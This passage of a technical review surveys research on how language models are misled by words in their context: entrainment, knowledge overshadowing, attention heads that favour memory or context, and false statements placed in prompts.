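The form of the prompt probably explains why the large losses in the base models seem to conflict with Niu and colleagues' finding that a related fact slightly raises the right answer's probability on average. Niu and colleagues ended their prompts just before the answer ("They are"), while Liu and Chu ended theirs with a question, after which a base model may write almost anything. Some of the lost accuracy probably reflects a change in the kind of text the model produced. When Liu and Chu used the model's own earlier response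 as the context, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma fell from 80.8% to 53.2%, although nothing in that context favored a new answer. The tuned models' smaller losses after a true statement are a more plausible estimate of displacement, and Mistral had no loss.

Larger models repeated the context somewhat less readily. On questions about opinions, entrainment in the Qwen3 family fell from 3.91 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 3.35 for the 32-billion-parameter model. This means the context multiplied the probability per token by about 50 in the smaller model and about 29 in the larger one. But the context also raised the probability of other opinion sentences that were not in the prompt, and this effect grew with model size in every family tested. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models rely less on the exact words of the context and more on its topic or style. If so, a larger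 model may be less likely to repeat "France" but more easily influenced by things associated with it.

### The heads behind the effect

Niu and colleagues looked for attention heads responsible for entrainment in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. They gave each head a switch that could set its output to zero, then used an optimisation procedure to search for the settings that most increased the right answer's lead over the mentioned word while switching off as few heads as possible. They ran a separate search for each relation and tested the result on held-out facts.

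For capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. Without any context, the distracting word ranked about 1,757th on average among the model's possible next tokens. With the context, it rose to about 38th, and switching off the 36 heads lowered it to about 1,290th. For other relations, the search selected between 30 and 110 heads, roughly 3% to 11% of the total, and switching them off increased the right answer's lead each time.

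The measured side effects of turning off these heads depend on the metric. Niu and colleagues report small losses of 0.2% to 3% on tasks such as spelling correction and translation. For factual recall, they prefer to check whether the right answer is among the top 3 or top 10 tokens, since several answers can be valid. But displacement concerns the top answer, where the losses can be larger. Turning off the heads for capital cities lowered the accuracy of the model's top answer from 72% to 54.5% on questions about a landmark's country, but raised it from 37% to 60.3% on questions about national languages.

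The search can also select different sets of heads. When Niu and colleagues repeated it five times for capital cities, any two runs shared 32% to 55% of the heads that either had selected. Chance would give less than 5%, so the selection was not random, but other heads can evidently have similar effects.

Because the sets differed between relations, Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation. Two later studies revise this conclusion. Liu and Chu searched for heads separately for each of 16 relations and kept those found in at least half of the searches, which came to 2% to 4% of all heads. Switching off these shared heads reduced average entrainment across six models from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01.

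Accuracy recovered less evenly. With the shared heads turned off, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B rose from 77.7% to 82.2% on questions with a distracting context, almost matching the 82.8% it achieved without one. The base version of Gemma-2-9B rose only from 7.8% to 9.3%, compared with 61.5% without a distracting context. Something else must be the main cause of its errors, which fits the suspicion that many of them don't come from the context displacing a stored fact.

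Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested the claim of specificity more directly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They took 19 relations from four broad groups, such as parts of things and kinds of things, and used prompts like "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They kept only cases where the model preferred the right answer without the first sentence and where that sentence reduced its lead by at least 0.5 logits. About three quarters of the prompts qualified. Their measure of success is:

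*recovery = lead regained by switching off the heads / lead lost to the added sentence*

If the added sentence cuts the lead from 6 to 2 and switching off the heads restores it to 5, recovery is 0.75. Heads found for one relation worked best on that relation, less well on others in its group and least well on relations from other groups. Still, a set of 80 heads found by searching all the relations together had a slightly higher average recovery (1.46) than sets tailored to each relation (1.40). Of these 80 heads, 75 were also found in at least one single-relation search. Switching off heads that those searches rarely selected had almost no effect, with a recovery of 0.08.

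Llama-3.1-8B seems to have a shared set of heads that carry words from the context to the answer, plus others that matter more for particular relations. Zheng and Shi report similar results for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The shared set also did less damage to ordinary recall than the sets for single relations, perhaps because a search on one relation also picks up heads that the model needs to answer questions of that type.

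However, a recovery above 1 means that switching off the heads increased the right answer's lead by more than the added sentence had reduced it. The intervention must therefore do more than cancel the cue, so the size of its benefit does not show how much of the original error these heads caused.

### How much the word "not" helps

None of these experiments on heads used a denial. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) compared denials with false assertions in seven Pythia models. The prompts began with a statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" or "The capital of Poland is not London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. A third version put about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the denial and the question. The table shows how often the model gave the wrong capital a higher probability than the right one.

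| Pythia model | "is London" | "is not London" | "is not London", then text about plant cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| 410M | 89% | 81% | 84% |
| 1B | 84% | 68% | 51% |
| 1.4B | 47% | 27% | 83% |
| 2.8B | 29% | 9% | 64% |
| 6.9B | 54% | 23% | 52% |
| 12B | 51% | 9% | 26% |

The word "not" makes no useful difference in the smallest model, but in the largest it cuts the preference for the wrong capital from 51% to 9%. Fouilhé and colleagues found that when the prompt contained no such statement, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals, so some of that 9% may be capitals the model did not know.

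The last column is harder to explain. In the five largest models except the 1B one, unrelated prose between the denial and the question made the wrong capital more likely, although a denial might be expected to lose influence with distance. With true statements about other countries' capitals in the gap instead, the figure for the 2.8B model was 20% rather than 64%. A model's ability to use "not" in a short prompt is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in a longer one.

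The study covers 31 models, including Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, but reports these figures for denials only for Pythia. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from Dutch for newer models. It tested ten models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on short stories. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The story is incoherent because she had not eaten an apple before. Yet the models gave "apple" a higher probability than in a version where the fruit she had not eaten was a green pear.

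So a negated mention still makes a word more likely in these newer models. But the stories do not test stored facts, and a higher probability does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer. People show a similar effect: Takmaz and colleagues note that in the Dutch experiments that supplied these stories, readers' eyes moved more quickly over the incoherent word after an earlier negated mention. Still, few people would place the Eiffel Tower in Chicago after reading a denial, and Jiang and colleagues assumed that a denial would not confuse a human reader.

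## The singer in North Korea: when a common association hides a rarer one

In the Eiffel Tower prompts, a sentence that a researcher added made the wrong answer more likely. A question can also mislead a model on its own if some of its words point to a more common fact. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. In their view, "North Korea" is so closely tied to Kim that the word "singer" has little effect. They call this *knowledge overshadowing*, in which common knowledge suppresses rarer knowledge that shares part of its wording.

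Zhang and colleagues do not show that the model could name a North Korean singer under any other wording, so the example does not demonstrate displacement. The same problem affects the examples the group used to introduce the idea a year earlier, in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They used OLMo-7B because its training text is public, which let them count how often it mentions each combination. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model named Fei-Fei Li but also two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. By their count, the training text mentioned male AI scientists 431 times and female ones not at all, so the model may have had few women to recall.

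### Measuring the imbalance

To study the effect more precisely, the 2025 paper compares two sets of true statements, a common set with m statements and a rare set with n. Both sets contain the same *shared tokens*. Each also has its own *distinguishing tokens*, which should change the answer. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing token is "singer" and the other six are shared. Two ratios describe the imbalance:

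*relative popularity: P = m / n*

*relative length: L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens*

Here L is (6 + 1)/1 = 7. A high L means the words that should change the answer make up only a small part of the prompt.

The outcome is the *relative hallucination rate*, where a hallucination is a fluent but false statement:

*R = HR / RR*

R is HR divided by RR, where HR is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt and RR is how often it gives the common answer to the common prompt. If a model answers "Kim Jong Un" to 90% of prompts about North Korean politicians and 45% of prompts about North Korean singers, R is 0.5. Dividing by RR corrects for common facts that the model failed to learn, but not for rare ones, and a model that never learned the rare facts could also give the common answer.

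### What happens when the imbalance doubles

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary, which let them set P and L exactly. P ranged from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They varied one quantity at a time and found that R rose roughly in a straight line with its logarithm:

*R = α log(P / P_c)*

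The constant α sets how steeply R rises, and P_c is the value of P at which the line reaches zero. The formulas for L and model size have the same form, with their own constants.

Under this law, every doubling of P adds the same amount to R. Suppose, for example, that R is 40% when P is 5 and that each doubling adds 10 percentage points.

| P | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
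| R according to the law | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 100% | 110% |

Raising the ratio from 5 to 10 takes five more common statements for each rare one, and raising it from 40 to 80 has the same effect but takes forty more. The last value is impossible for a model that has learned the common facts perfectly, because it cannot give the common answer to more than 100% of the rare prompts.

The 2024 results show this flattening. Zhang and colleagues trained nine existing models further on random sequences. Raising the imbalance from 25 to 50 increased Mistral-7B's hallucination rate from 88.1% to 99.8%, so doubling it again to 100 could add at most 0.2 points. In eight of the nine models, the second doubling added less than the first. The law can therefore describe only a middle part of the curve.

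An S-shaped curve levels off at both ends. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted one to the accuracy of scholarly references that 16 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, produced on 24 topics:

*quality = σ(a × log(parameters) + b × log(papers on the topic) + c)*

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Model size and the number of papers together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

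Larger models did better in this test, whereas Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models. Both can be true, since a larger model may recall more facts overall and still be more prone to give the common answer when two facts share most of their wording. But the evidence that size itself causes overshadowing is fairly weak. In the 2024 experiments, the average overshadowing rate within the Pythia family rose only from 77.3% at 160 million parameters to 82.1% at 2.8 billion. The rates near 90% came from Llama-2 and Mistral, which differ from Pythia in more than size. Better evidence that larger models rely more on memory comes from prompts that contradict a stored fact, such as the one about the capital of Poland.

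### From random tokens to sentences

Zhang and colleagues next trained existing models further on invented facts written in English. In one set, the answer was "Dubai" for five events and "Istanbul" for one, and the models tended to answer "Dubai" whatever the event. In another, the common fact was that 8 is less than 11 and the rare one was that 9.8 is greater than 9.11. The lines fitted to the random sequences predicted the new hallucination rates with an average relative error of 8.0%, which is 4 percentage points if the true rate is 50%.

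This is a good result for a prediction made from meaningless tokens, but the new tasks followed the same template and had known values of P and L. The earlier experiments also suggest the constants can change with the material. At an imbalance of 10 to 1, Llama-2-7B had a hallucination rate of 78.5% on random sequences and 45.7% on questions about the dates of invented events.

Natural text is even further from these conditions. Unlike in random sequences, a real singer's name occurs there in many different sentences, alongside songs, places and other people, each of which can help a model tell the singer from a politician. There is also no reliable way to count every phrasing of a real fact, so P is hard to measure outside an experiment, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

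In a model that was already trained, they could vary only L. They asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box was to be alive, and it answered 0%. When they described the box at greater length, still stating that the cat was dead, it answered 50%, the usual answer for the famous thought experiment. This is closer to displacement than the singer example, because GPT-4o answered the shorter prompt correctly. But this is only one example, and the longer prompt also resembled the original thought experiment more closely.

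To explain the law, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the model's error on the common statements. One term of the bound is:

*√(log(1/δ) / 2m)*

Here δ is the probability that the bound fails. Quadrupling the number of common statements, m, halves this term, so the model should apply the common pattern more reliably to new examples. But the bound covers only the common statements. It does not show that the model will give the common answer to rare prompts, and it does not imply the logarithmic law.

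### Finding the word the model neglected

If the model still stores the rare fact, changing how its output words are selected might recover it. Zhang and colleagues propose a method for this called CoDA (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge), which needs no further training. In their example, a Qwen model was asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning and answered "Yoshua Bengio", who is Canadian.

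CoDA masks one token of the question at a time and compares the model's probable answers with and without it. If masking "African" barely changes them, the word had little influence. The method calculates a score from these comparisons, with a bonus for answers that are probable only when the word is present, and uses it to decide which word the model neglected. It then ranks the candidate answers by:

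*log P(answer | full question) − log P(answer | question with the word masked)*

With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate | Full question | "African" masked | Ratio | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| An African researcher | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 2.30 |

Bengio is the more probable answer to the full question, but the word "African" makes the other candidate ten times more likely, so CoDA chooses that candidate. Its subtraction removes the support that an answer gets from the rest of the question. Subtraction alone could also favor a very unlikely word whose probability happened to rise, so CoDA considers only candidates with at least 1% of the top candidate's probability.

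Zhang and colleagues report gains of 27.9%, 13.1% and 18.3% on three tests. These are differences in percentage points, each for one model on one test or part of a test:

| Test | Answer counted as correct | Model | Ordinary decoding | CoDA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadow, random sequences | The rarer answer | Mistral-7B | 21.6% | 49.5% | 27.9 |
| MemoTrap, proverbs | An unusual ending that the prompt requests | Llama-2-7B-chat | 28.8% | 41.9% | 13.1 |
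| NQ-Swap | A false answer inserted into a passage | Llama-2-7B-chat | 8.5% | 26.8% | 18.3 |

Only the Overshadow test measures whether a model recalls a rarer fact from its training. In MemoTrap, the model must end "Actions speak louder than" with a word such as "thoughts" instead of the familiar "words". In NQ-Swap, it must repeat a name that researchers put into a passage in place of the true one. Higher scores on these two tests mean the model followed the prompt more closely, and in NQ-Swap this requires an answer that is false in the real world.

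The Overshadow result is the best evidence that some of the rare facts were hidden rather than missing. CoDA supplies no facts and leaves the weights unchanged, so the model must have drawn on something it had already learned to produce the additional correct answers. But about half of the answers were still wrong, and the method became less effective as P and L increased. Its effects on Llama-2-7B were small and mixed on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy fell from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU, a broad exam, and rose from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA.

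### Are wrong answers usually the popular ones?

If overshadowing affects ordinary models, they should often replace an obscure right answer with a better-known wrong one. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the directors of movies, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. Depending on the subject, about 40% to 70% of the wrong answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) were more popular than the right ones. About 20% to 40% of the wrong answers shared more Wikipedia articles with the entity in the question than the right answers did.

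The pattern was strongest for basketball players. The median wrong city had articles in 186 Wikipedia editions, compared with 75 for the right city. The pattern reversed for movies, where the median wrong director had articles in 5 editions and the right one in 21.

The models were also least accurate on basketball, where only 13% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were distinct, so it named the same cities repeatedly. A model that has never learned a player's birthplace has a better chance of being right if it guesses a large city, since many players come from large cities. Much of the pattern may therefore reflect missing knowledge, and Ni and colleagues describe their findings as correlations.

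*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test that changes the popularity of the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions but keeps the questions the same. The table shows accuracy on 874 questions that require a model to combine several facts.

| Model | Random wrong options | All wrong options more popular than the right one | All wrong options less popular |
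|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The popular options did not lower the three open models' scores. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous name with little connection to the question can be easier to rule out than an obscure but plausible one. When they combined one very popular wrong option with two moderately popular ones, the open models' scores did fall by about 3 to 6 points. Claude and Gemini scored about 9 points lower with the more popular options than with the less popular ones, which is better evidence that popularity can mislead a model.

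Abdallah and colleagues also tested five open models on questions that each had already answered correctly without options. When every wrong option was more popular than the right one, the models chose correctly on only 52% of these questions. Much of this loss may come from the multiple-choice format, since such options did not lower overall accuracy in Llama, Qwen or Gemma. The finding that 99.8% of the errors went to a more popular option is uninformative, because every wrong option in that condition was more popular.

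The rank of the right answer among a model's possible next tokens is another clue to whether a fact is hidden or missing. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident errors by Mistral-7B, Qwen-8B and their base versions. When the errors were about well-known facts, the right answer had a median rank of 5 or 6. When they were about obscure facts, the median was between 16 and 42, and more than a third of the right answers were outside the top 100. This makes overshadowing a more plausible explanation for errors about fairly familiar facts than for errors about very obscure ones. However, a high rank doesn't prove that the model knows the fact, since it can also rank an answer highly because it is the right type of thing. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) likewise links errors driven by an entity's own associations mainly to popular entities, as in the case of Barack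 Obama and Chicago.

### Elon Ganor becomes Elon Musk

Popularity statistics do not show how a model arrives at a particular wrong name. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) try to follow that process through the layers. They apply the logit lens to the position where the answer will appear and keep the highest-scoring words at each layer. To connect these words, they find the prompt token that most strongly supports one of them, replace it with an unrelated token and measure how much the probability of another word falls. The resulting map links ideas that the same parts of the prompt support.

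One of their prompts describes Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur. By the final layer, words associated with Elon Musk dominate the map, and the model gives "Elon Musk" a much higher probability than "Elon Ganor". The two men share a first name, and phrases about founding technology companies fit both. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the error to associations in the training data that pull the vector towards the more famous person.

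The example is an illustration and doesn't test whether the model had learned who Ganor was. The main experiments used models of 135 million to about 1 billion parameters, which may have learned little or nothing about him. The map also has the same limits as the logit lens.

For a broader test, Bhatia and colleagues used short puzzles with an ambiguous word, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river. They calculated how well the vector at each layer matched the intended meaning:

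*alignment score = alignment with words that fit the context / alignment with all retrieved words*

In Qwen3-0.6B, words about rivers dominated the map at layer 15, but words about money had replaced them by layers 23 and 27. Across the puzzles, lower scores at the final layer went with higher error rates (a correlation of −0.86). This is expected because the model calculates its answer directly from the final vector. The shift in the middle layers is more informative because it shows the wrong meaning growing stronger before the model produces an answer.

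### Which phrase triggered the error?

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) looks for the words in a prompt that cause a particular error. In one example, a model must name a successful singer born in New York, and the answer already begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model can produce "Elton John", who was born in England. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely, because he wrote songs for the film. As in the Eiffel Tower prompts, the mention strengthens an association even though it is negated.

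Sun and colleagues call such a trigger a *subsequence*, meaning tokens that occur in a given order but not necessarily next to each other. They define its association with an output as:

*association = log [P(output | prompt contains the subsequence) / P(output)]*

If "Elton John" appears in 1% of all responses but in 20% of responses to prompts that contain the trigger, the association is log 20, or about 3.0. If the subsequences act independently, these associations add up:

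*log P(output | prompt) = log P(output) + sum of the associations of its subsequences*

The model outputs the wrong name when that name's total exceeds the right name's. This resembles the additive account of the Colosseum, except that phrases contribute to the total instead of attention heads. Treating the phrases as independent is a strong assumption, however, because "Lion", "King" and "Lion King" overlap, so adding their contributions partly counts the same evidence twice.

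To find a trigger, the researchers create 512 variants of a prompt by randomly replacing tokens with similar ones, then search for the subsequence most strongly associated with the false output. To test that subsequence, they keep only its tokens, fill the rest of the prompt with other text and check whether the same false output returns. When the subsequence contained half the original tokens, the error returned in 46.5% of cases for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% for OLMo-7B. With the best competing methods for finding influential tokens, it returned in 19.8% and 27.5% of cases, respectively.

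In one case, GPT-4o received a link to a research paper and summarised a different, famous paper about the Adam optimisation method. Fragments of the link reproduced the error even when they were placed among random words. For biographies, the triggers were less reliable, reproducing the false statements in 29% of cases for Llama and 17.3% for OLMo.

Because OLMo's training text is public, Sun and colleagues could also check where the triggers came from. They calculated how often documents containing a trigger also contained the false output. This frequency correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. The documents need not have contained false statements, since a trigger and a name can occur together in true text.

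## The capital of Poland: when the prompt states something false

The prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" states the wrong answer outright, unlike a denial or a loose association. A model that replies "London" may simply be using the information in the prompt.

A model is often right to use information in the prompt that contradicts what it learned in training. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football world champions. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, so a model trained before then needs the prompt to correct it. But using the prompt this way does harm when someone has planted a false statement in a document the model reads. An update and a falsehood can have exactly the same form, and often the model has only its own knowledge to tell them apart.

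*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Models therefore do not seem to be most open to correction where they most need it. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted resistance more consistently than the entity's popularity did.

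A prompt can specify whether a model should answer from its own knowledge or from a supplied passage. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) first identified answers that each model gave consistently, then added passages that agreed or disagreed with them. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. It also made the opposite mistake when told to rely only on the passage, scoring about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its own answer. Many of the questions had more than one defensible answer, so the plausible passages were not necessarily false, but the instruction made clear which answer to give.

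Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all repeated the false answer at least 97% of the time. In many of these cases there was no correct answer to displace, since the five models in the study answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without the sentence. But models also abandoned answers they had got right. When the prompt included the model's earlier answer, GPT-5.5 still switched to the false one on 98.2% of the 279 questions it had answered correctly, and Llama 4 Maverick did so on 56.6% of the 221 it had answered correctly.

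For 100 of the questions, a different prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the models to use their own knowledge. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, compared with 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. GPT-5.5 and Claude therefore seem more likely to have been deferring to the original prompt than failing to recall the fact.

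### The first experiments on capitals

The prompt about Poland comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others and ran the resulting 62,992 prompts on Pythia and GPT-2 models. They then counted how often a model gave the *memorised answer* ("Warsaw") and how often the *stated answer* ("London").

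Models gave the memorised answer more often when they were larger and when the prompt was about a country that appears often in the Pile, the text on which Pythia was trained. They were also less likely to repeat a false capital the more often it appeared in that text. For example, they repeated Beijing less often than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, perhaps because they had stored which country Beijing belongs to. In knowledge overshadowing, by contrast, a famous wrong answer has the advantage.

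Yu and colleagues also used direct logit attribution to find heads that favored one answer over the other. They then changed a head's influence by multiplying what it copies by a number α:

*new head output = α × original head output*

Suppose a head adds 2 to the "Warsaw" logit and 0.5 to the "London" logit, which gives "Warsaw" a lead of 1.5. With α = −0.7, the head adds −1.4 and −0.35 instead, so "Warsaw" loses 2.55 logits relative to "London".

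In Pythia-1.4b, applying α = −0.7 to head 7 in layer 15 raised the share of stated answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Shifting the model towards memorised answers, which would protect it against planted falsehoods, was much harder, and the best adjustment raised their share only to about 50%.

The head mostly promotes geographical words, so it probably supplies place names rather than favouring memorised answers in general. When Yu and colleagues applied the same setting to the more varied facts in CounterFact, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer answers stated in the prompt, and more answers that were neither.

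### Thirty-one models and six relations

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on their 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They used 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries and added five relations from ParaConflict, a dataset introduced in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025). The last column below shows how closely the models' ranking by size matches their ranking by memorised answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

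| Relation | Prompts | Memorised answers, average | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 47,299 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Sport of an athlete | 532 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Author of a book | 500 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Headquarters of a company | 500 | 7% | 0.77 |
| Founder of a company | 203 | 7% | 0.81 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | 0.43 |

These figures include facts the models never learned. To see how much this mattered, Fouilhé and colleagues also tested each fact without a false statement in the prompt. Across the six relations, recall rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest, and reached 78% in the Ministral-3 base models. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors, so they had no memorised author for the false statement to displace.

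This check affects how the last column should be interpreted. The correlation with size is weakest for capitals and official languages, the two relations that all but the smallest models had learned well. Some of the stronger correlations probably arise because larger models have learned more authors and founders, not because they rely more readily on what they have learned. The effect of size also varied between model families. For capitals, the correlation was 0.90 among the Qwen3 base models but only 0.14 among their post-trained versions.

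The effect of frequency held up in 17 of the 31 models. Because most developers do not publish their training text, Fouilhé and colleagues used general word counts to estimate how common each country's name is. Pythia-12B gave the memorised capital for 10.9% of prompts about the tenth of countries with the rarest names and 74.5% of prompts about the tenth with the most common names. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

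Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens compared with Pythia's 300 billion, may have learned even rare countries thoroughly. Their word counts may also be a poor match for Qwen3's training text. Frequency may also have made little difference in post-trained Qwen3-14B because it gave so few memorised answers to these prompts (at most 2.4% in any group). But that cannot explain the result for the 14B base model, which gave memorised answers about a quarter of the time for both the rarest and the most common countries.

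### Post-training can push either way

*Post-training* turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that follows instructions. In Qwen3, it lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points on average across the six relations. In Ministral-3 Instruct, it raised the share by 20.9 points on average, and by 41.4 points for capitals alone. The direction of the effect also varied by relation within a single model. In Qwen3-8B, post-training raised the share by 5.2 points for capitals but lowered it by 59.8 points for book authors.

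Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text, without the formatting that post-trained models normally receive, and counted only the first ten tokens of the response. Plain text keeps the inputs identical but tests post-trained models under unfamiliar conditions, and the ten-token cutoff doesn't let reasoning models reason before they answer.

Elsewhere, instruction tuning has mostly made models more likely to answer from memory. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and found that tuned models tended to accept false statements less often than base models. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. After a single false sentence, the base versions gave the stated answer 65% to 87% of the time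 and the tuned versions 22% to 37%. But when a longer passage supported the same falsehood, both versions gave that answer 88% to 100% of the time.

The training method helps explain why results differ. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in nine ways and tested it on 1,089 facts it already knew. Before training, the model chose the prompt's answer in 55.8% of the cases where it gave either that answer or the one it remembered. Five versions of reinforcement learning raised this share by at most 3.6 percentage points. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised it by 8.7 points, and from 58.6% to 96.4% on questions like those in the training data.

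Despite these differences, at least seven of the eight most influential heads stayed the same in every version that Gupta and Gupta examined. Pandere and colleagues likewise found that only two or three heads per model switched between favoring memory and favoring the prompt. Post-training seems mainly to change how strongly existing heads act.

### The wording around the falsehood

How a prompt presents a claim also affects whether a model accepts it. Du and colleagues expressed each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways. "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to authority were among the more persuasive forms, while "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was among the least. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted false colors in about 90% of cases when the prompt used confident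 wording such as "The grass is definitely purple", but in about 14% when the prompt called the claim an unverified rumor. Discounting a rumor is sensible, but the word "definitely" is not evidence for a claim.

More surprisingly, the wording of the question can have as large an effect. Fouilhé and colleagues report an effect of up to 80 percentage points in their abstract and up to 95 in the body of the paper, but the two figures describe different comparisons. The 80 comes from a test of Pythia models and measures changes in how often they favoured the *stated* capital. The 95 is for post-trained Qwen3-14B and measures changes in how often it gave the *memorised* one. That model never gave the memorised capital after "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and similar questions, but gave it 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent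 for another country.

The false statement was the same in both cases. Qwen3-14B still had the correct capitals stored, but testing only the first wording would have suggested that it always follows the prompt. The results may have differed because a question placed directly after a statement resembles a reading exercise, whereas "Of course" introduces something everyone knows.

Supporting detail had a more consistent effect. ParaConflict elaborates on each falsehood in passages of about 120 tokens. One says that Amazon has its headquarters in Tokyo, calls the city "the strategic heart of Amazon" and describes the decisions made there. Replacing the single false sentence with such a passage increased the share of stated answers in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 points (median 19). The largest rise was in the Qwen3-8B base model, from 39% to 97%.

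Length alone could not explain this in most families. When Fouilhé and colleagues put the 128-token plant-cell text from their test of denials between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's preference for the stated capital rose from 29% to 93%. But the same text lowered the preference by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 points in the Ministral-3 3B base model. When the text came before the false statement, Pythia-2.8B preferred the stated capital in only 41% of cases. Stating the falsehood twice in a row had a more reliable effect in Pythia, raising the preference to between 85% and 97% at every size.

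### Heads that switch roles

If some attention heads always supported the answer from memory and others always supported the answer in the prompt, adjusting them would be a simple way to control which answer a model gives. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) took this approach with GPT-2 XL. It ranked the model's 1,200 heads once by how much they supported the answer from memory and once by how much they supported the answer in the prompt, and called the top 5% of each ranking *memory heads* and *context heads*, respectively.

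Li and colleagues found that a head's role depends on how the prompt presents the falsehood. Using capitals that Gemma-2b had stored, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the stated answer after a single false sentence. They then removed the same heads in prompts where a whole paragraph supported the falsehood.

| Head removed | Change in the stated answer's probability, one sentence | Change, whole paragraph |
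|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The last two heads made the model less likely to repeat the falsehood in the short prompt and more likely to repeat it in the long one. Removing head 3 in layer 9 to make the model follow a one-sentence update would therefore make it less likely to follow the same update in a paragraph.

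To explain how one head can do both jobs, Li and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer. A head in its second layer attends both to the entity, from which it retrieves the stored answer, and to the answer stated earlier in the prompt, which it copies. The stored answer wins when:

*e^a × r > e^b × c*

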